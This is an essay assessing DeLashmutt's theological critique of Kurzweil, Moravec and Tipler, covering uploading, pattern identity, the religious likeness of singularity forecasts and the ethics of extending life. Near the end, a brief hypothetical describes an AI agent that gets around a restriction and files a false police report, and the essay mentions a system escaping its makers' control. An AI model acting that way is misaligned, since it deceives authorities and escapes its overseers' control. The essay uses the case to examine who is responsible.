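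The charge about progress is only partly right. In the same essay, Kurzweil warns that an ordinary college laboratory will soon be able to make pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He worries that nanobots could copy themselves out of control and endanger all life, or that a government or an extremist group could put them in the water supply to read and control people's thoughts. He supports a ban on machines that can replicate in a natural environment, and favours making nanobots get their copying instructions from a secure central server. So DeLashmutt's complaint about a messiah with no dark side does not apply to him. But Kurzweil criticises particular machines but never questions the general direction of progress. He believes that the good uses will outweigh the bad, and that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to halt progress.

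### Moore's law and the wish to live

DeLashmutt weakens his case by saying that Kurzweil bases all his speculative science on "the constancy of Moore's Law". He objects that most experts, and Moore himself, do not expect the law to hold for ever. But Kurzweil agrees with them. In the 2001 essay, which DeLashmutt cites, Kurzweil predicts that Moore's Law will end by 2019 and bases his argument on the broader law of accelerating returns.

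A better objection would have been that Kurzweil draws too much confidence from so few cases. He counts at least four times when a new method of computing replaced an exhausted one, and infers that another will come whenever one is needed. He names candidates, including nanotubes, optical computing and DNA computing, but nobody could know in 2001 that any of them would arrive on time. Yet when he asks whether the growth of computing will end with Moore's law, he answers "Don't bet on it".

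DeLashmutt also misdescribes how Kurzweil reasons about death. He says Kurzweil offers "something like a cosmological argument", in which our technology must be able to overcome death because we need it to. The comparison is odd, since a cosmological argument runs from the existence of the world to its cause. The argument he reports from Kurzweil is only that people hate death and put great effort into medicine, so they will inevitably look for a technical cure. It doesn't follow that they will find one.

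Kurzweil fills that gap with his data on computing, and in the 2001 essay he rejects the inference that DeLashmutt attributes to him. He explains that when he writes of destiny or a spiritual quest, he is describing where the process leads, not his reasons for expecting it. He thinks money drives technology. At his speech-recognition company, each slightly smarter version sold better than the last. The previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company could not give away the one before that. He expects millions of these small improvements to add up to intelligent machines.

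A writer can have motives that he doesn't state as premises, and Kurzweil ends the essay by telling readers to look after themselves so that they live to see the singularity. To show that the wish to see it produces the forecast, DeLashmutt would still need a case where Kurzweil's forecast went against the evidence. The lifespan forecast, whose date Kurzweil has now pushed back by about two decades, might be one, but it was not yet due in 2006.

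### Bodies and communities

According to DeLashmutt, Moravec thinks that "neither the body nor the world nor community affects the subjective experience of mind". But one page earlier, DeLashmutt lists how a new body would change people's sense of time and space, their social life and their inner life. In a note to the thesis, he also says that Moravec expects posthumans to be social, and that their new bodies will radically change what it is like to be them.

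In Moravec's *After Life*, changes to body and community alter almost everything about a mind. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster than before could solve the equations of motion for a falling object before deciding whether to catch it, or read a whole etiquette book during an awkward moment at a party. Boredom would be crippling, so it would be one of the first things to edit. A month would feel like a century, so memory would have to grow as well. Later, people would trade memories until they shared most of them.

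DeLashmutt conflates two claims. Moravec holds that one pattern would feel the same in a brain and in a computer, and the words DeLashmutt quotes express only that claim. Moravec does not think the pattern stays the same when its body and company change. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) says that a transplanted human mind would need a consistent sense of having a body, real or simulated, to stay sane. A mind that had lost even this could "in no sense be considered any longer human". This remark shows that Moravec thought bodies mattered. Filiss, in *Uploading*, quotes it as a refutation of pattern identity, but it doesn't refute that view because the pattern has changed by then.

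DeLashmutt could fairly have said that Moravec values bodies only as equipment. In *The Senses Have No Future*, Moravec looks forward to sending messages straight to the thinking parts of the brain, which would make all the senses obsolete. This differs greatly from the Christian hope that God will raise and transform the body itself.

The reading of Kurzweil has the same fault. In the *Zygon* article, DeLashmutt describes evolution in Kurzweil as the release of "pure spirit" into the cosmos. Yet in notes to his thesis that he left out of the article, he records that Kurzweil gives uploaded minds virtual bodies so that they can move around and stay distinct from one another. Kurzweil himself says that "a disembodied mind will quickly get depressed". He wants intelligence to fill matter and turn "dumb matter into smart matter", rather than to escape from matter as a Manichean would. His goal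 is closer to the Christian hope for a renewed creation, so a more accurate reading would have helped DeLashmutt's comparison.

### Is the pattern a soul?

DeLashmutt says that these writers rely on dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct things, much as many Christians have relied on it to explain how a person survives death. But a strict dualist thinks a mind could exist without anything physical to support it. Moravec's pattern can leave any particular carrier, but in his uploading stories it always moves to another, such as a computer, a tape or a laser beam. If its last copy were destroyed, the pattern would be lost. Philosophers usually call this kind of view functionalism. A functionalist identifies a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of, and can consistently believe that everything is physical.

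The other two writers' predictions depend on hardware just as much. According to DeLashmutt, Tipler's main problem is finding a medium that will last, which nobody who believed in an independent soul would need. Kurzweil says that data do not necessarily last for ever and gives the example of a magnetic tape from a 1970 minicomputer that hardly anyone can still read. A mind file would survive only if people kept backing it up and moving it to current formats.

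Moravec's own language, however, gives grounds for the charge. In his 1986 essay *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he grants that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications", even though mind comes entirely from matter. He then separates the mind from its hardware in steps. In a large computer, the processes that make up a mind could keep moving between processors, leaving the mind with no fixed place. A programmer could also transform the program mathematically. Moravec compares this to how the young Gauss added the numbers from 1 to 100 by making fifty pairs that each came to 101. After a radical enough transformation, one event in the old program might survive only as a correlation between events in distant machines. Moravec thinks the person would still be there, because "soul is in the mathematical equivalence".

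Next, Moravec imagines a book that describes a person completely, and a superintelligent reader who works out what that person would go on to do and feel. He then asks whether the reader is necessary, since the person's future experiences already follow from the description. If not, the pattern needs no carrier, and Moravec says he is not prepared to go further for now. He returned to the subject in *Existence as Ascription*, where he says that the link between a computer and a conscious mind inside it is an interpretation, a way of reading the computer's storage locations as sensations, moods or beliefs.

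So DeLashmutt is wrong about which view uploading requires but right about where Moravec's thinking was heading. The best evidence for the charge is the 1986 essay, which his article does not cite.

An article in The New Atlantis likewise compares uploading to a voodoo priest imprisoning a soul in a doll. The soul it describes remains while the body's atoms come and go, and Kurzweil says almost the same of his pattern. The pattern plays the role of a soul without being one, because a person must keep it to survive death. That is enough for DeLashmutt's argument, since an eschatology requires some account of how persons survive, but the account need not be dualist.

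### What is left of the reading

DeLashmutt's main claim, that these predictions are an eschatology, holds despite the mistakes about Moore's law, need and the body. Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil all predict what will happen to death, persons and the universe. Moravec and Kurzweil have nothing like a last judgment, though, since a brain scan would save the wicked along with everyone else. Some of the best evidence for the claim is in parts of Kurzweil's 2001 essay that DeLashmutt does not discuss. Kurzweil complains there that cosmologists treat intelligence as "a bit of froth" on a universe that will end the same way whatever anybody does. He expects intelligence to overcome gravity and "create the Universe it wants", and he calls this the goal of the singularity.

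Kurzweil also says that evolution produces more knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, and that people have described God as having these qualities without limit. He concludes that evolution moves towards our conception of God but never reaches it. DeLashmutt is right that no God acts in Kurzweil's story, but God is still present in it as an ideal.

This affects the third error. Kurzweil treats technology as a means, but he seems to value evolution unconditionally, calling it the purpose of life. DeLashmutt quotes that remark but focuses on the machines. Evolution comes a little closer than a computer to passing Tillich's test, because Kurzweil at least points past every finite stage to something infinite. DeLashmutt could reply that each stage is still finite, and that no number of finite stages amounts to the unconditioned.

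## Whether the likeness to religion matters, and whether death should be put off

People have often told Kurzweil that his forecasts are a religion. In about 2009, the website Science Cheerleader asked him about the taunt "geek Rapture". (The Rapture is the moment when some Christians expect Jesus to take believers up from the earth.) He replied that his critics imagine he started with the religious idea and worked backwards, but that his ideas "come from a scientific analysis of technology trends". He added that religion arose before science and that people need to update their philosophies.

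In his books, though, he uses religious language freely, and Cannon (2014) collects many examples in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Bill Gates tells Kurzweil that his optimism is almost a religious faith, and Kurzweil answers that "we need a new religion". He says the old ones served largely to "rationalize death", because until recently people could do little else about it. The new one would take respect for consciousness from traditional religion and respect for knowledge from the arts and sciences. It would have no God until intelligence had filled the universe and woken it up.

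Kurzweil's reply is compatible with the religious language, because it is about where his forecasts came from, and someone can reach a belief by studying graphs and then build a life around it. But the reply covers only part of what he believes. A graph of computing speeds can support a forecast about computers, but it can't show that the universe has a destiny, as he also believes. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess puts him beside Hegel and Teilhard, who also described history as a long climb towards pure mind, and says such visions are "grounded in faith".

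### What follows from the likeness

A forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Astronomers predict that the sun will eventually burn up the Earth, and nobody rejects this because many prophets have predicted something similar. Some critics nevertheless treat the likeness as a reason to disbelieve the singularity forecasts. Jaron Lanier told Kushner (2009), for *When Humans & Machines Merge*, that the singularity is a new religion "and a particularly kooky one at that". In the press profile *i robot*, the biologist P. Z. Myers calls it "New Age spiritualism".

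Myers also argues, more convincingly, that Kurzweil's claims about biology fail even a casual check. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, John Horgan likewise bases his doubts on the state of the science. He compares Kurzweil's followers to clever Catholics and Buddhists only to make the fair point that a belief isn't credible just because clever people hold it.

The likeness does give readers a reason to check the forecasts carefully. Lanier remarks that fanatics always expect the end of time in their own lifetime. Kurzweil, born in 1948, now expects medicine to defeat ageing in 2032, when he would be 84, and the singularity to come when he would be 97. People who badly want something tend to find reasons to expect it soon. To judge whether Kurzweil has done this, readers have to look at his evidence and his record, which is mixed.

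DeLashmutt argues that the hope in these forecasts functions as a religion, and that technology is a poor object of ultimate concern. His argument doesn't require the forecasts to be false. The second claim would be true even if everything Kurzweil predicts happened on schedule.

Similar imagery proves neither claim. Plenty of people enjoy stories about uploaded minds without surrendering their lives to the idea, so on Tillich's definition DeLashmutt has to show what the hope means to a particular person. He can do this well for Kurzweil, who calls evolution the purpose of life, takes hundreds of supplements to stay alive until the technology arrives, and hopes to recreate his dead father. The case is weaker for Moravec, who can accept the robots going on without him, and there is hardly a case for a casual reader of their books.

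### Other scholars who found the same pattern

Robert Geraci describes the religious pattern in more detail than DeLashmutt does, and calls the outlook of Moravec, Kurzweil and several others "Apocalyptic AI". Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from a world in which good people suffered. They expected God to defeat evil soon, set up a new kingdom and give the righteous glorified bodies. In Apocalyptic AI, people suffer from slow brains and early deaths, evolution takes God's place, and the saved live as software in a virtual world.

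Unlike DeLashmutt, Geraci studies how these ideas shape public life "whether or not they are plausible". In his survey of robotics hobbyists, 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind. A committee of the US Congress discussed the singularity in a 2007 report on nanotechnology. More than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found on a NASA campus with money from Google. This is good evidence that people were paying attention, but weaker evidence of what they believed. Most contributors to a special issue on the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, were sceptical, and many people at Moravec's own institute told Geraci they had never discussed his claims.

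Geraci also thinks the desire to upload minds grew out of the apocalyptic tradition, the kind of claim Kurzweil rejects. Geraci's best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where Shinto priests held rituals to welcome early industrial robots into factories and the engineer Masahiro Mori wrote that robots share in the Buddha-nature. So a different religious background seems to go with different hopes for machines. Two countries are too few to establish a cause, though, and Geraci asks for more research.

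In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, a 2011 popular article in Religion Dispatches, Geraci says that whether the forecasts are right probably matters less than the growing number of people who believe them. That view is harder to defend now that machines do much of what Kurzweil said they would. Anyone deciding what to do about these machines needs to know which of Kurzweil's other forecasts to take seriously.

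Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares Kurzweil with popular American evangelicals instead of ancient writers. The closest match is Hal Lindsey, whose 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* suggested that the last events could come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Both men expect the cosmos to change within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know beforehand. Cole-Turner notes that believers usually respond to a missed date by keeping the faith and revising the details, as the first Christians did when the dead failed to rise within a few decades. Kurzweil has revised his forecast for lifespan in much the same way.

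Cole-Turner thinks the main difference between Lindsey's story and Kurzweil's is the part humans play. In Lindsey's they do almost nothing, while in Kurzweil's they build the machines that start the process. Once those machines are cleverer than people, they take over, and Cole-Turner wonders whether humans would then be only a "launch vehicle". This counts against DeLashmutt's complaint that the futurists turn the last things into something people can control, because Kurzweil expects people to begin the singularity but unenhanced humans would not control what followed.

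In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), the scholar of Jewish thought Hava Tirosh-Samuelson divides transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, into two strands. People in the first want to improve bodies and minds now, with drugs, implants and genetic engineering, and she calls this strand straightforwardly secular. The second, apocalyptic strand is the hope of living for ever as software. DeLashmutt's reading fits the second strand much better than the first.

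She argues that transhumanism functions as a religion because it has leaders, authoritative texts, shared values and a story about where history is going. This test is social, so a movement could pass it even if most members held its beliefs lightly. A solitary inventor could pass Tillich's test, which is personal.

None of these three *Zygon* articles cites DeLashmutt, although his had appeared in the same journal. Their authors therefore seem to have reached his description independently, which makes the articles useful support for it. They don't support his verdict, because none of them applies Tillich's test.

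Other writers think Kurzweil's ideas resemble religion because they descend from it. In *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* (2008), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman traces Kurzweil's hopes to theosis, the Christian teaching that humans can become like God. He follows the idea from Paul through Luther to Hegel, who thought that God becomes fully actual only through humanity's growing consciousness. Kurzweil gives this task to posthumans. DeLashmutt could answer that Kurzweil departs from the older teaching by having people raise themselves up instead of God raising them.

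For some believers, trusting a machine and trusting God need not be alternatives, because they think God works through what people make. Tirosh-Samuelson discusses Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who believed that God had given humanity the job of raising the dead by scientific means. She also describes the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members believe that humans can progress towards godhood and that technology can help them. Lincoln Cannon, its former president, is pleased by the likeness to religion and takes Kurzweil as evidence that religion is evolving instead of dying. DeLashmutt could still object to these believers' theology, but he could not say that they hope for nothing beyond the machine.

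People have committed atrocities because they thought they were carrying out God's will, and Zimmerman worries about what somebody might feel entitled to do in order to wake up the universe. That worry would remain whether or not anyone called the goal religious.

### Postponing death and conquering it

At the end of the *GOLEM* paper, DeLashmutt moves from theology to ethics and argues that technology could only delay death, because "death postponed still awaits its claim". Christians hope instead for resurrection. Paul taught that Christ defeated death by dying and rising again, and that those who belong to him will rise too. DeLashmutt concludes that for a Christian, avoiding death amounts to avoiding salvation.

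DeLashmutt is right that a longer life is still finite, but that is no reason not to delay death. Removing an inflamed appendix also leaves the patient mortal, and no one objects to the operation for that reason.

The claim about salvation is too strong even on Christian terms. DeLashmutt cites 1 Corinthians 15, but later in that chapter Paul says that not everyone will die and that God will transform those still alive at the end. On this view salvation depends on Christ's death, and a believer could apparently receive it without dying. A more defensible claim would be that people who never expect to die may never look for salvation. A long life might encourage such complacency but would not require it.

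### Whether wanting a long life is selfish

DeLashmutt also calls radical life extension "an ultimately selfish and self-centred enterprise" that sets one person's life against the lives of others. He supports this with the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's remark that a person "who has not confronted suffering or death has no depth". Fukuyama thinks these experiences connect people to one another.

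The quotation doesn't support the charge. Fukuyama is talking about character, and a shallow person need not be selfish. The argument also conflicts with DeLashmutt's previous one. If technology only postpones death, people who live to 300 will still have to confront it, and they will probably have lost more friends by then.

Taken at face value, the charge would count against ordinary medicine too. Average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, mostly because fewer children die and doctors can treat infections. Nobody thinks that parents who vaccinate a child are denying death. DeLashmutt could distinguish healing from removing a natural limit, and the thesis does contrast Kurzweil's early machines for blind and deaf people with his later attempt to overcome death. But doctors routinely move supposedly natural limits, and DeLashmutt does not say where healing stops.

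Tillich's idea of ultimate concern gives DeLashmutt a better way to say when trying to put off death is objectionable. He objects to treating survival as the thing that matters unconditionally. Someone who only takes vitamins and has annual check-ups could treat it that way, and someone who takes a drug that adds fifty years might not. On this version, the objection is to a person's attitude, so it gives no reason to stop research on extending life.

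Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, makes a fairer complaint about selfishness. DeLashmutt reports in the thesis that Joy feared only the richest people would get these technologies, and asked who would take responsibility for everyone left behind. Transhumanists reply that the same progress will make everyone rich enough to afford them. Kurzweil's experience with speech recognition, where each old version soon became nearly worthless, somewhat supports this reply. But people who die while the price is falling will not benefit. Joy's worry is a good reason to share treatments widely, and it applies to any expensive new medicine.

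The philosopher Nick Bostrom reversed the charge of selfishness in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). In his story, a dragon representing ageing demands thousands of people to eat every day. Nobody can hurt it, so over the centuries people come to accept it. The king's officials run trains to deliver the victims efficiently, spiritual men promise another life without the dragon, and scholars say that a limited life is a blessing. Engineers eventually find a way to build a missile that could kill it. At a public meeting, the king's adviser on morality defends the dragon until a small boy whose grandmother it has eaten shouts that the dragon is bad. The missile works, and the king realises that starting earlier would have saved millions of people.

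Bostrom criticises the habit of finding reasons to accept a disaster because it was once unpreventable. His argument works well against Fukuyama but less well against DeLashmutt, who believes death is an enemy that Christ has defeated. Still, the spiritual men in Bostrom's story suggest how such a belief could become an excuse for doing nothing. Bostrom also makes the choice easy by giving the king one enemy and a weapon that works. Real governments have to weigh research on ageing against cheaper ways to save lives now.

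Bostrom's fable also shows that someone can favour life extension without holding an eschatology. He wants people to have more healthy years. After the dragon dies, his characters can still fall off cliffs, and they have no promise of salvation. DeLashmutt's main criticism does not apply to this position.

Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973) offers a better secular argument for limits on lifespan than Fukuyama's. Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a woman has been 42 years old for 300 years and has become cold and bored. He argued that someone who lived forever would either run out of things worth doing or change so much that the original person no longer had a stake in the future. Moravec accepts the second outcome and looks forward to it. Even if Williams is right, he has shown only that a life should end at some point, which could be long after 80.

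### The neglected present and the faults people keep

DeLashmutt next charges that the futurists devalue the present. He argues that if people today are mainly raw material for posthumans, their lives matter only as a step on the way. He admits that Christians such as Paul and Teilhard also stress what people will become. But he says that for a theologian like Pannenberg, the coming kingdom of God is already present, and its presence gives today's world a value of its own.

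The contrast is with one sophisticated kind of Christianity. Rick Warren, an evangelical pastor whom Cole-Turner discusses, has sold more than 30 million copies of a book that calls life on earth a "dress rehearsal" and a "preschool" for eternity. Lindsey tells readers who dislike their looks that they will get "a glorious new body". The charge that the futurists are selfish and neglect the present would also apply to these popular Christian writers.

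The charge still deserves an answer, because such neglect could do real harm. Geraci reports that several critics think these hopes draw attention away from present problems, and that advocates reply that future technology will solve many of those problems. This reply nearly confirms the criticism. It would be a good one if the technology were certain to arrive and help everyone, but people who are ill or poor now can't rely on that.

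In the thesis, DeLashmutt borrows another objection from Joy, who became alarmed about intelligent robots after hearing Kurzweil at a technology conference in 1998. Joy suggested that if people scattered to the stars, their problems might follow them. DeLashmutt applies this to uploading, writing that technology might let people build a new Eden, but they would still have the faults that got them expelled from the first one.

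A faithful upload would have this result, because a copy that left out a man's cruelty would not be accurate. The futurists can answer that people would edit their minds afterwards, and Moravec expected the market to help, since he thought that "antisocial software would sell poorly". The novelist Charles Stross instead imagines machines that trade uploaded minds as currency. Stross seems closer to the truth about markets, because ruthless software would sell well to anyone who profited from it. People would also have to choose the edits with the judgement they already have. Joy's objection shows that uploaded people would still need most of the moral help they need now, but not that uploading would be bad.

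### Keeping people responsible

DeLashmutt's alternative, the theology of technology, starts from those faults. At the end of the thesis, he says that a community's shared values and the gospel should steer invention towards genuine human need, and that it is not enough for an invention to be possible or profitable. He cites Wiener, who wanted outside control over research in cybernetics, and approves of Joy's proposal to give up some lines of research. He also recommends science fiction because it prompts people to ask what a machine would do to their lives.

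DeLashmutt's standards are sensible as a practical proposal, but they lack detail. Suppose a company invented a drug that added twenty healthy years. His standards would not forbid it, since it would meet a need, but they would lead people to ask who could get it and what they wanted the years for. He doesn't say how communities with different values should settle a disagreement about the drug, or who would enforce the answer.

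AI agents are a harder test for DeLashmutt's view, because he defines technologies as tools that extend human will. For example, a company might test an agent on the live internet, and the agent might get around a restriction and send the police a false report.

DeLashmutt's definition doesn't fit the report, which extends no one's will because nobody at the company wanted to mislead the police. His view of responsibility fits the case better. The company built the agent and chose to give it access to the internet. The makers of an AI agent can be responsible for what it does, just as an owner is responsible when a dog bites someone, whatever the owner intended. But this makes responsibility depend on control. If a system escaped its makers' control completely, they would be to blame for building and releasing it, though nobody could answer for what it did next.

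Catholic teaching also keeps responsibility with people. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican doctrinal note, says that only the human being, not the machine, is truly a moral agent. It also describes putting a human artefact in God's place as idolatry, which is similar to DeLashmutt's complaint about misplaced hope. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.
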